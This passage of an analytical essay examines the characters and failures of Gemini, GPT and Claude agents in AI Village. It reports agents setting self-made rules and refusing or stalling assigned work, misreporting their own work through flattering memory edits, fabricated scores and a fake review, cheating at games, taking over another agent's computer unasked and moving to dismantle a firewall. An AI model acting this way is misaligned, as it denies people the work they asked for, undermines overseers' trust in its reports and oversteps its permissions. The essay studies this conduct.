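Gemini 3 Pro, which had joined on 19 November, reacted differently to being corrected. It tended to describe the Village in military terms, calling the blogging goal a mission to "infiltrate and influence industry blogs" and its inbox a "war of attrition". When Binksmith politely asked the agents to stop pasting large blocks of encoded data into the chat, Gemini 3 Pro recorded an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT". The request was probably about a script Gemini 3 Pro had invented, which split files into encoded chunks that agents could send one another in chat.

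Binksmith had also said that Gemini models were "particularly prone to misinterpreting their mistakes this way". Gemini 3 Pro responded by asking for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz take this as unwillingness to accept Binksmith's word. It was, but it was also a sensible way to settle the question. The volunteer could not reproduce the bugs. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the episode in its memory, claiming that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing and leaving out Binksmith.

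AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a profile whose life story a Claude model wrote, gives a more flattering account. In it, the agent immediately retracts everything, apologises to the team and replaces the Atlas of Friction with "The User Guide to a Stable Reality". Both accounts could be largely true, since one concerns what Gemini 3 Pro told its teammates and the other what it wrote for itself. But an immediate retraction is hard to reconcile with the request for a volunteer.

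Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more honest record than Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemini 3 Pro's may have been more useful because the agent now remembered the environment's stability as its own finding. The profile quotes Gemini 3 Pro as saying, "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." But by leaving Binksmith out, it also lost his warning that Gemini models were especially likely to repeat this mistake.

### How the belief spread

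The Claudes also came to believe in the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe them as usually the most stable and trusting agents in the Village, and think Gemini's technical-sounding terms, such as "Phantom Edit Desynchronization", led them to distrust what they saw on their own screens. Some agents then stopped attempting tasks they could do. Kozobarich and Horwitz compare this to learned helplessness, a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure even once success is possible.

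The way the agents' memory worked reinforced the belief. Kozobarich explains that an agent can often check its action log if it notices a mismatch during a session. Later it has only the conclusion in its notes, and other agents may already have built on it. She quotes GPT-5.4, which wrote that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later".

o3's imaginary mailing list had spread in the same way a few months earlier, but the list sent the agents searching, and the search kept failing. A belief in bugs does the opposite. It gives an agent a reason not to click the button, and an agent that doesn't click never finds out that the button works. When an agent did try and missed, the miss looked like one more sighting of the bug.

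The belief also gave the agents reasons to dismiss the people who could correct it. At times they thought the staff were gaslighting them, or accused the staff of an "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". Once they convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them in two months, although staff normally posted in the chat every week.

Kozobarich and Horwitz call their article far from rigorous. They give no count of abandoned tasks and don't name the Claudes that gave up. Gemini was probably not the only source of the belief, because Claude models had already blamed websites for their own errors in the merchandise contest and with the eighteen "unsolvable" Sudoku puzzles. Some of the trouble in late 2025 was also real, since the agents found that the same files looked different on different computers.

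### Relaxed thoughts and dramatic messages

Around the beginning of 2026, the chain of thought that viewers could read from both Geminis became more casual. The agents swore, liked the phrase "easy peasy", and often treated a problem as a simple misclick. In their chat messages and memories, they still reported bugs and persecution.

If the visible reasoning was Gemini's own, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have known that it was misclicking while telling everyone that the platform was broken. Kozobarich and Horwitz also noticed that, during a competition, it congratulated the leading agents in the chat while its reasoning described DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "smug bastards" and included the vow "I'll get them." They wondered whether it was strategically hiding its thoughts.

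The observers' best guess is that the tone changed because a smaller model had begun to summarise Gemini's raw reasoning while playing the part of Gemini. The best evidence is that some passages begin with remarks such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which would make sense from a model that had just been told to impersonate another. The observers also saw what they took to be the summariser's leaked instructions to respond as if it were the one thinking the thoughts. Summaries of agents' reasoning were not unusual in the Village.

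The guess weakens the case for masking. If a second model wrote the visible text, it may have added the swearing and resentment for colour, and "just a misclick" may be its own interpretation. It could also have captured something real that Gemini kept out of the chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz leave the question open because only the raw reasoning could answer it. Time quotes the insult as something Gemini vowed in its personal log, and describes its logs as "fraught with grandiosity and a sense of persecution". The article does not mention that another model may have written the lines.

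The evidence for grandiosity, at least, does not depend on the logs, since the Great Misinterpretation was an entry in Gemini's memory. The evidence for confusion does not depend on them either. In the same period, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to click a chat icon that did not exist on its toolbar, opened the calculator instead, and reported a "chat-to-calculator bug". It believed it was receiving messages through the imaginary icon, while using the real chat to tell the others that it could not reach them. An agent that secretly knew it was misclicking is unlikely to have done this.

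Gemini 3 Pro believed it was operating in a "simulated 2025" and suspected it was in a test, so it wanted to make sure it was "a 'good agent'". The observers link this to a general tendency of Gemini 3 models to doubt that time has passed since their training data ended.

### The manifesto and the nine minutes

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from thinking its computer was faulty to believing it was under attack. In its "Hostile Environment Manifesto" it claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". It built a simulation so that others could experience this, and ended many of its messages with "The watch is unbroken." The agents' goal at the time was to play computer games. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini did not play its assigned text adventure once in the week before 22 June, but recorded 58 "systemic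 hostile attacks". It was also trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant peer-to-peer network, so that it could publish the manifesto there.

A claim that an adversary is interfering is harder to disprove than a claim that there is a bug, because if the program works, the adversary may have let something through by mistake. When Gemini searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a graphical program for changing the computer's firewall rules, it got an ordinary list of results. It took them as evidence that someone was blocking its searches, announcing that the query had "successfully bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword.

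On 22 June, Tekofsky moved all the agents into one chat room and asked them to spend the week helping Gemini, whose computer they could control through a web browser. She also asked them to stick to what they thought was "logical and real", which allowed them to disagree with Gemini. Fifteen models joined, and Claude Opus 4.8 immediately said that this was probably too many.

The staff's step-by-step account in AI Village begins with GPT-5.1, which did not want to lose its progress in a game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. Seconds later, Gemini 3.1 Pro began taking over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro then thought it had spotted the adversary and decided to dismantle the firewall, the software that blocks unwanted connections. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 "strongly" recommended that it stop.

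Claude Haiku 4.5 spoke to Gemini like a therapist, while reminding itself in its reasoning not to assist Gemini in its delusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited thirty seconds to see how this went, then told Gemini, in the staff's paraphrase, that it was all in its head. Gemini 3.1 Pro called this a "game-induced delusion" and decided to calm the situation before taking over the computer, which nobody had asked it to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game to distract Gemini, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed. Opus 4.8 then realised the agents were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that they all wait.

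Gemini said it would prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall program that, according to the staff, its makers had abandoned in 2005. In its reasoning, it chose the agents it considered most "hesitant" as partners. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to touch the firewall rules, and said Firestarter would be the wrong tool for changing them anyway. Opus 4.8 asked Gemini not to use it. Gemini decided that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative", followed the agents' advice and found, after nine minutes, that everything worked. Gemini concluded that the watch had "been handed to the group". Opus 4.8 replied that "the watch was never under siege" and urged it not to fall into the same reasoning again.

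Gemini was advised to run two simple commands before changing anything, and the results settled the matter. One command, curl, fetches a web page, and the other simulates installing a program. Both worked. GPT-5.4 also checked the network and found that the download page for Hyphanet loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections in Firestarter's list were routine firewall behaviour. Gemini must therefore have opened Firestarter at some stage, despite its promise. Gemini wrote that the tests "conclusively" disproved the blockade and that it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary.

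AI Digest puts Tekofsky's message at 16:00 and the agents' arguments at 17:04, so the nine minutes probably run from when the agents began to talk, not from her request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that account, and another copy of the model took part in the events. Sonnet 4.6 credits the tests in the account, and thinks Gemini had been locked into a view that made testing it "feel like defeat".

Carrigan, in *When LLMs give each other therapy*, gives more credit to the conversation. He thinks the Claudes got Gemini to state an assumption so that they could examine it together. This describes Opus 4.8 well and Sonnet 4.6 less well. In general, the Claudes in this episode addressed what Gemini believed, the GPTs addressed what it was about to do to its computer, and the other Geminis tried to take over or change the subject.

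Social pressure may have mattered as much as the evidence or the tact. More than a dozen colleagues told Gemini the same thing within a few minutes, and the Claudes had once come to believe in bugs because a confident colleague kept reporting them. The tests and the pressure came together, so nobody can tell which changed Gemini's mind. Unlike Binksmith's corrections, though, the tests gave Gemini results on its own screen.

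The agents spent the next half hour or so helping Gemini install Hyphanet after all. Several of them typed into its terminal at once and garbled the commands, until Opus 4.7 told all but one of them to stop. Gemini had wanted the network for its manifesto, but used it to publish its retraction, titled "A New Doctrine". DeepSeek-V3.2 offered to write Gemini a manifesto about the Unbroken Watch. Sonnet 4.6 objected, and also refused to go along when DeepSeek tried to push an invented performance measure on Gemini as it recovered.

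### What lasted

Staff found the full correction in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and again a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again and tried to achieve them, but it was no better at them than before and immediately went back to struggling with its user interface. Staff concluded that it had gone from treating everything as a delusion to treating everything as a bug, though its mood had improved.

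AI Digest's profile of the agent, which a Claude model updated in November 2026, is more pessimistic and says the retraction "didn't hold for long". This need not contradict the staff's account, because they published it on 3 July, eleven days after the intervention, and the relapse could have come later. The profile does not date the relapse or describe a second manifesto, so it may mean only that Gemini went back to blaming its tools.

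Twice in November, Gemini misread the output of a command that lists its code repositories and panicked that they had all vanished. It also reported that the search and filters on a website were "completely broken", then conceded that its way of testing them was flawed. According to the profile, some of Gemini's difficulties with typing and browsing were real, but it blamed the tool before checking and took back its claims only when someone showed it the logs.

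In its November memory, Gemini did assign some blame correctly, writing that its "initial overconfidence" had led to four failed code submissions in a row, which blocked the team. It called this a "crucible of public failure" and the true beginning of its engineering career. The style is the same as that of the Great Misinterpretation a year earlier, but this time Gemini named the failed submissions.

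### Despair as a cause

In the summer of 2026, AI Digest published a guest post that presents Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend. Soon afterwards, the staff mentioned a "deeper analysis" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost certainly this study, while writing in AI Village about an incident in which OpenAI's research agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They reported in one sentence its conclusion that despair had pushed the model into misalignment, but did not explain how the analysis reached it or which of Gemini's actions counted as misaligned.

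The staff used the finding to support their own hypothesis. OpenAI's agents had mostly faced impossible tasks. The Village's agents have also had goals they could not achieve, such as reducing global poverty, but they did not turn to desperate strategies. Staff think this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success, and the agents probably know it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is their exception. It gets tangled up in both easy and hard tasks, so in their view, simply being an agent that runs for months is an impossible task for Gemini. They describe its state in 2025 as despair and in 2026 as "beleaguered".

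The evidence comes from a single agent, with no control group. Other agents failed for long stretches without deciding that someone was attacking them. Grok 4 spent days unable to type web addresses, and GPT-5 never managed to log in to the chess site. Difficulty alone therefore can't be enough to produce that belief. The order of events in July 2025 also fits the theory poorly. Gemini had been listing bugs for days before it published its plea for help, so on that occasion the false belief led to the despair.

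"Compounding" fits the record better than despair. Gemini first blamed bugs for its misclicks, then suspected a system that adapted to it, and finally an intelligent enemy. Each explanation was reasonable if the previous one was true, and Gemini kept reading in its memory that the previous one was true. By June 2026 it was ready to remove a real protection from its computer to defend itself against an attacker that did not exist. This required no harmful aim and probably no despair.

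### Accurate reports and calmer Geminis

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in this period mostly concerned its own computer. All seven of its promotional emails in 2025 were accurate, and Kozobarich and Horwitz write that it "isn't known for hallucinations or false reporting", apart from episodes such as the imaginary chat icon. Its later record is worse. In 2026 Gemini once announced that someone had published an "unauthorized" fake serial that was actually its own work, and in November other agents repeatedly corrected it for inventing or misattributing quotations. In their August post, staff wrote that "Geminis will casually make up data", without saying which model.

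The profile of Gemini 3 Pro describes a self-appointed senior engineer who checked other agents' claims, quite unlike the agent at war with the Village. It did this over 316 hours, until it left on 9 March 2026. When the team celebrated putting a project online, it tested the address and found that the project was not there. In a contest to publish breaking news, it had no stories one day because everything it had found was old or unverified. It told the others, "I refuse to publish noise." It also repaired the competition entry of its rival, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that the judges could grade it fairly.

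The Claude model that wrote this life story was generous, and Kozobarich and Horwitz were looking for drama, so each account leaves out much of what the other includes. Gemini 3 Pro's last memory has material that fits both accounts. It gives the agent's motto as "Precision over Haste", and it includes a section on "security intelligence" with a risk assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Gemini planned to watch closely. The agents were then playing the game with a secret saboteur, so some suspicion was part of the task. But Sonnet had just told everyone that it had drawn the saboteur role and declined to sabotage anything.

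Gemini 3.1 Pro joined on the day Gemini 3 Pro left. During the same game, it mistakenly declared an emergency over "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" in a proposed code change. According to AI Digest, it took the blame the next morning and offered to restore the change it had wrongly closed. After it missed a launch day, it explained that it had miscalculated its pause. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to blame the system for mistakes like these, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro simply admitted them.

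Its accounts of its successes were less reliable. It discovered that it could have a script play an arithmetic game and claimed thousands of completions. In November 2026, its goal was to gain as many followers as possible on a social network. It had 63 when it recorded in its memory that it had "successfully achieved" maximisation. One research project required it to have a language model evaluate 160 items, but it had no access to one. It wrote a script that produced scores from what it called its "known priors", and admitted this after GPT-5.5 caught it.

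## How the GPT agents described their role

The first GPTs in the Village presented themselves as helpers. By 2026, most GPT agents described their role as checking other agents' results, as GPT-5.5 did when it caught Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring items with a script. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, which arrived in July 2026, spent much of their time waiting for requests.

### The helper and the auditor

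GPT-4o's memory from the first fundraiser, in AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, begins "As part of the team" and mostly lists what "we" had done. The only job GPT-4o claims for itself there is "actively managing the browser environment to support smooth operation and engagement", which meant closing tabs, as the viewer Zak had suggested. When Zak told it on the first day to stop using the computer, it replied, "I'm currently not using the computer, as requested", and offered other help.

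o1 listed a tendency to pause during long tasks among the weaknesses of its teammate GPT-4o, and Tekofsky joked that GPT-4o could sleep all day. GPT-4o admitted that it had repeatedly opened Xpdf, a document viewer, instead of its email. The Claude model that wrote GPT-4o's life story thinks the program was actually XPaint. That story is also unreliable, since it says GPT-4o stayed in the Village until Day 190, when the agent actually left after 12 days.

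GPT-4.1, its successor, claimed a grander role. Its memory from 21 May 2025, which AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* reproduces, lists "Audit, meta-logging" and "protocol enforcement" among its duties. But AI Digest counted only six requests from GPT-4.1 to other agents, compared with 192 from o3. GPT-4.1 mostly reported on itself. On 5 May, while checking email drafts that o3 had marked as locked, it posted nearly the same message more than 40 times in half an hour, saying that "Per protocol" it was "pausing all review and audit actions". When viewers asked it to stop, it acknowledged each request several times.

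GPT-4.1 sent 2,948 messages in 64 hours. Tekofsky suggests that fast servers may explain the rate, but they don't explain the repetition. She also wrote that GPT-4.1 "had to be sent to bed" to keep it from spamming the chat, which is probably why staff replaced it on 22 May.

In the same memory, GPT-4.1 noted that the agents should "never reference AI or automation in public content" for the story event. By November 2026, according to AI Digest, GPT-5.2's notes contained the opposite rule, that every web page it published had to state that GPT-5.2, an AI, had made it. Staff may have asked for the newer rule.

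### GPT-5 and its records

GPT-5 joined the Village on 18 August 2025. About a week later, Tekofsky wrote that it seemed free of its predecessors' faults so far, although it had started its first goal, the games contest, by creating a spreadsheet. It chose Minesweeper at beginner level, played for two weeks without winning and, as far as staff could tell, reported its results truthfully. By November, staff had not caught it in an obvious falsehood outside its charity emails, though Tekofsky warned that it had been in the Village for much less time than most of the other agents.

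Tekofsky was more critical in her review of the whole year, calling GPT-5 and o3 "notorious" for working on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned goals. o3 went off task by using its master sheet to claim a central position, while GPT-5 did so by collecting proof of what it had done.

GPT-5 showed this habit even in a role that should have discouraged it. In July 2026 staff made it the village prankster and told it not to destroy value. According to AI Digest, it built a "Surprise Lab" of decorative changes to web pages, which other agents had to opt into and could undo by removing a link. It then spent weeks checking whether the pages for its bigger surprises had gone live. When Binksmith prompted it, GPT-5 conceded that this silent watching "may undershoot actual surprise". From late August it mostly certified that chapters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's serial novels had loaded correctly.

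### The election of January 2026

On 5 January 2026, Binksmith asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes several Claudes and Geminis proposing voting procedures and candidates' platforms. The Village then had three GPT agents, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Staff later wrote that all three went off to form an infrastructure team for the election, and that Gemini was unimpressed.

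GPT-5 drew up a timetable and a ballot in Google Forms, but nobody published the form. Nearly an hour after the deadline, the agents switched to approval voting in the chat, where each could back as many candidates as they liked. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek won the run-off with seven votes out of eight and chose to build an interactive fiction game.

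The next day, the Village's goal still read "Elect a village leader", and the agents wondered whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week. o3 had also settled a leadership question by announcing a rule, but o3 had made up that rule, which kept it in charge. GPT-5.1's ruling favoured another agent and had some basis in the goal, under which the leader would choose "this week's goal". But the agents held another election on Friday, before the week was over. DeepSeek won by nine votes to none, and the other candidate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for DeepSeek.

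Staff cite the infrastructure team as an example of agents replacing the assigned goal with one of their own. That is a little harsh, because an election needs a ballot, and the work would have been useful if the form had appeared. The GPTs were not the only agents that liked maintenance. Gemini 3 Pro called itself "The Groundskeeper" that week, and Claude Opus 4.5 did much of the repair work on the game. But Claudes and a Gemini were also in contention for the leadership, while no GPT reached the run-off.

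### Careful counts and a game of Wordle

GPT-5.1 introduced itself in November 2025 as a "gap-filler and fast executor". A year later, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, its memory read "I almost never do discovery; I review, structure". The change followed at least one serious failure as a reviewer, when GPT-5.1 made up a verification report for a nonexistent proposed code change during the saboteur game of March 2026. It confessed, then made it a rule to fetch the code before reporting on it.

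In July, staff asked GPT-5.1 to maximise ethical behaviour in the Village. It campaigned against ranking individual agents, under the slogan "measure systems, not souls". It also pushed changes to two other agents' code repositories without their consent and repeatedly named GPT-5.6 Terra in answers after Terra had asked it not to.

The later GPTs were more careful with their own numbers than the Claudes. The best comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both had to attract daily players to a puzzle game from July 2026. Opus 4.7 had counted signals from its page as daily users. AI Digest quotes GPT-5.5 warning that its counts included its own tests, "so I won't treat current counts as organic DAU" (daily active users). In its final report, GPT-5.5 said that the number of players had "stayed tiny and fragile".

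GPT-5.4's goal was to get its art hung in people's homes. It counted only works that people confirmed were on the wall, and by November it had three permanent placements, according to AI Digest. When someone told it they were printing a picture that night, it recorded only that they were printing it.

This accuracy did not make the agents effective. GPT-5.5 conceded that 57% of its actions were pauses, more than it "should defend". During the 2026 charity fundraiser, GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history to see what was going on. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compared this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given new tasks. GPT-5.2 instead audited colleagues' work without being assigned to, until one of the leaders objected. It replied that it would "stay idle unless assigned".

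Staff also reported that GPT-5.5 cheated in 2026 at Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. They cited this and o3's pasted personality-test result to support a sweeping claim that GPTs had "blatantly cheated from the start". GPT-5.2 may also have cheated, at chess. According to Tekofsky's review, the only checkmates in the December 2025 chess tournament came from agents using Stockfish, a chess engine. GPT-5.2 checkmated an Opus, according to its life story. If both accounts are right and the game was part of the tournament, GPT-5.2 used Stockfish too.

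The Wordle case seems at odds with GPT-5.5's scruples about its player counts, and its life story leaves the episode out. But cheating at a game is different from misreporting the result. GPT-5.4 won the number puzzle 2048 by changing the saved game data in its browser, and said so. GPT-5.2 labelled its wins in the text adventure Zork "automation-assisted replay". The Wordle case is therefore better evidence of how far GPT-5.5 would go for a score than of whether its reports can be believed.

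### The GPT-5.6 agents wait to be asked

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra joined the Village on 9 July 2026. In August, staff called Sol the least bossy agent there and DeepSeek-V3.2 the bossiest. AI Digest's counts of requests between agents fit the staff's description of Sol.

| Agent | Requests to others | Requests received | Share it agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 24 | 96% |
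| GPT-5 | 87 | 116 | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 191 | 224 | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 314 | 222 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 | 182 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 | 125 | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 24 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43 | 22 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 11 | 27% |

Sol asked another agent for something only once in 740 hours, but it was also the GPT least willing to take instructions. The GPT-5.6 agents agreed to requests less often than the older agents did, but this is based on few requests, and their assignments partly explain it. From their arrival until November, each had its own goal and so had a reason to decline, whereas the older agents had spent months on shared goals.

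Sol's goal was to earn as much mana as it could, mana being the play money on the prediction market Manifold. It set strict limits on its own trades and hardly traded for weeks. It first defended the delays, then admitted to Binksmith that the process was "not maximizing mana well enough". It finally changed course because of criticism from Nervli, a person outside the Village, which Claude Fable 5 passed on. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes the agent's reply that its "self-authored controls have compounded into goal-defeating paralysis". Sol made about 16 trades that day and ended with a profit of roughly 1,515 mana.

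Luna had more reason to talk to others, since its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. It needed no approval to message them, but staff found its memory filling up with its own rules against bothering or messaging anyone. With staff approval, Luna posted six public messages on other projects' GitLab pages, and it never followed up when nobody answered. After that, according to AI Digest, it would act only on a "fresh, explicit, Luna-directed invitation" that specified the work and when to stop. After an automatic reminder that it was idle, it answered, "I'm enforcing the consent boundary for my assigned goal."

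Luna described its inactivity as a principle, a reasonable one in a Village whose agents had spammed strangers. But Luna was supposed to be seeking an invitation. When Binksmith asked whether waiting was the best approach, Luna conceded that some of its pauses were not, but kept waiting. Nervli told Luna that its replies sounded like a test protocol.

Terra had to maximise views on its YouTube channel. It published one short video on its first day and had three after four months. It told the reminder system that it would not "manufacture uploads" to satisfy "activity cadence". Binksmith asked Terra about this, and it wrote that when it found a legitimate way to make progress, "I should act rather than pause". Its memory from 5 November, in AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*, still prescribes "strict, silent, integrity-first, Terra-specific trigger-only standby".

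Terra's note is better evidence of a self-imposed role than similar notes from the following weeks. On 11 November the Village began a joint census of the world's AI agents, and its leaders told many agents to do nothing without an assignment. Luna cited such an order in its memory. Sol's note that "Long pauses are valid" and GPT-5.4's default of "silent standby" also date from this period, so they may partly reflect instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 idled too. Kozobarich mentions the automatic reminders in connection with it, and it once stopped work 80 minutes early. But it kept promising to make progress, whereas Luna and Terra argued that waiting was right.

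### Their own nature, and a thin record

The GPT agents wrote little about feelings while they worked. Most of what they published about their own nature is in their answers to the questionnaires. The Claudes tended to report a feeling and then doubt it, but several GPTs denied having a private inner life. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had no "private little mammal-life underneath the words". Luna said it had "no private sensory world", Sol said there was "no dim backstage where I continue humming", and Terra said there was "no private continuous afternoon behind the sentence".

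Sol's line is a fair description of a model that runs only when the scaffolding sends it a prompt. Luna's denial is harder to assess, because a language model saying it has no sensations is no better evidence than one saying it does. Luna also said it had wants of its own. It called part of the "helpful, polished assistant" a costume and said that its curiosity felt "more genuinely mine".

The three GPT-5.6 agents named almost the same discomfort. Luna said it sometimes mistook "fluency for certainty", Sol said fluency could come before certainty, and Terra said fluency could resemble certainty. Their worksheets were all recorded at 1:31 pm on the day they joined, before they had met, so they did not get the idea from one another in the Village. The older GPTs' answers vary more. GPT-5 complained of "thin continuity" and craved "threads that persist across sessions", while GPT-5.1 found "no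 clear edge where 'I' stop".

The eight agents from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 had together sent about 33,000 messages by November 2026, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Observers also wrote less about them. Between 13 February and 8 July 2026, AI Village published two posts about the Geminis and none about a particular GPT. Kozobarich's article quotes five Claude agents and only one GPT. Claude models also wrote the GPTs' life stories, often joking about their fondness for paperwork, so readers mostly learn about the GPTs from Claude's summaries.

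Luna and Terra left little record of themselves, and their requests to other agents reduced it further. Luna asked for corrections across dozens of texts when other agents published articles or statistics about its silences. Terra asked DeepSeek, GPT-5.1, a Gemini and a Claude to leave it out of their reports. Some of them did, but later mentioned it again.

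## Training, memory and company as explanations of the differences

Observers have explained the agents' characters by their training, the notes they keep and the agents they talk to. All three can shape an agent's habits, but they leave different traces. A habit that comes from training should appear in a copy with an empty memory, and in the same model when people use it elsewhere. A habit that comes from memory should grow over time and change when the notes change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hostile adversary appeared only after more than a year of notes about bugs. A habit picked up from other agents should depend on who shares the room. Before they had met, Luna, Sol and Terra each wrote that fluent text can pass for certainty, so they cannot have learned the thought from one another.

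### Likeness within families

In the late summer of 2025, when the Village had hosted 11 models, Tekofsky described them by company. She called OpenAI's models "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts" and described Anthropic's as earnest, agreeable workhorses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only Google model there, so she could not compare it with others from the same company. She admitted that it was less clear where the agents' characters came from.

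By early 2026 she had partly revised this view. She told Thing of Things that each new Claude Opus or Sonnet closely resembled the one before, but that the GPT models were "all over the place". GPT-4o flattered people, o3 seemed to seek power, and the GPT-5 models had so little character that she thought OpenAI had tried to smooth it out. The claim of family likeness therefore holds best for the Claudes, since models from the same developer can differ in character.

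The Claudes were alike even in odd details. When staff asked the agents to start blogs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote first essays about wondering whether you are conscious, and gave them the same title. Tekofsky does not say whether either had seen the other's title in the chat.

Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a "Gemini-ness" shared by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, a mix of drama, self-importance and a sense of persecution. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had been filling the chat with bug reports for months when Gemini 3 Pro arrived, so the newer model could have learned the style there. An episode from the chess tournament is better evidence of a family trait. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that buttons responded slowly and concluded that a person was pressing them on its behalf and getting tired. It used the tool for requesting human help to ask somebody to make themselves a cup of coffee,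 then returned to the tournament believing that this had sped up the interface. Tekofsky says that no other agent suggested this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also blamed ordinary interface trouble on an imagined agent, though it saw that agent as an adversary.

All these observers knew which model they were watching, and someone who expects a Claude to be earnest will notice the earnest messages. The staff's generalisations have also not always held. AI Village's claim that Geminis casually make up data, for example, does not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accurate emails from 2025. Removing the names from a sample of messages and asking readers to sort them by developer would show how much of the likeness between a developer's models they can still see.

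### Persona vectors

Tekofsky linked the characters she saw to research at Anthropic. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for traits in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They focused on evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making up facts).

For each trait, the researchers had another model write pairs of opposite instructions. One instruction might tell a model to invent details when it doesn't know the answer, and its opposite to admit ignorance. The model under study answered the same questions under both, and a judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that showed the trait, did the same for the answers that did not, and subtracted:

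v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. The researchers measured the trait in new text by calculating how far its activations lie along v. To check that v affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model was writing, and the model showed more of the trait.

They also found that further training on small sets of examples moved models along the same directions, and that the further a model moved, the more its behaviour changed. Even training on wrong answers to maths problems could increase traits such as sycophancy. A developer can therefore give a model a habit unintentionally, which is the only plausible way training could have produced o3's imaginary phone.

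Tekofsky wrote that she would be shocked if a persona vector for hallucination had not affected o3. Outside researchers cannot check this guess, because doing so requires access to o3's activations and OpenAI has not released the model's weights. Chen and colleagues tested their method on two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, that anyone can download. They expected it to work for other traits, but they did not look for a tendency to blame the interface or take charge of a team.

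Measuring a trait inside o3 or Gemini would not by itself show what caused it. The researchers found their vectors by changing a model's instructions, without any new training, and in the Village an agent's memory is part of its prompt. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had measured high on a "persecution" vector in June 2026, the cause could have been Google's training or 14 months of notes. Telling the two apart would require removing the notes and measuring again. The paper shows that such traits can have a measurable basis inside a model, but it supports the memory explanation about as much as the training one.

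### What the developers say they train for

Anthropic has published the most about the character it wants its models to have. *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that Claude wrote answers to messages and ranked them by how well they fitted traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and that Anthropic then trained the model on the rankings. The company decided against training Claude to deny having an inner life and taught it only that such things are difficult to know.

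This matches the doubts that the Claude agents express when they report their feelings, and their claims to be comfortable with uncertainty. Some of their behaviour also fits the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to own its mistakes without punishing itself for them, and Opus 4.5's dated corrections and Opus 4.7's long retractions come close to this.

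But the constitution also rules out even white lies, and the Claudes told charities that Heifer had adopted their tool. They sent those emails before the document was published, though Anthropic had asked for honesty long before. The constitution's stated aims predict how Claudes talk about themselves much better than how accurately they report their work. One possible reason is that a developer can easily prepare examples of questions about consciousness, but can hardly prepare for an agent writing its twentieth email about a benefits tool from notes that contradict each other.

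In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to claim confidently that they have subjective experience or that they lack it. If OpenAI kept that rule for GPT-5.6, Sol's "no dim backstage" and Luna's "no private sensory world" broke it. In September 2025 OpenAI also added guidance for agents on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects. Luna's refusal to act without a "fresh, explicit" invitation looks like an extreme version of that caution, even though its agreed task was to seek contact. This is only a resemblance, because the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, which may differ from what a particular model learned.

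Google has published guidelines on what its Gemini app should avoid producing, along with model cards that report capabilities and safety tests. I know of nothing in them that describes a character in as much detail as Anthropic's documents do.

None of the three companies wanted the habits the agents became known for, so if training explains these habits, they must be side effects. The best place to look for such side effects is in the same models' work outside the Village.

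### The same habits outside the Village

o3 was making things up before it had spent a week in the Village. In its system card of April 2025, OpenAI reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions, against 16% for o1. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct ones as well as more false ones.

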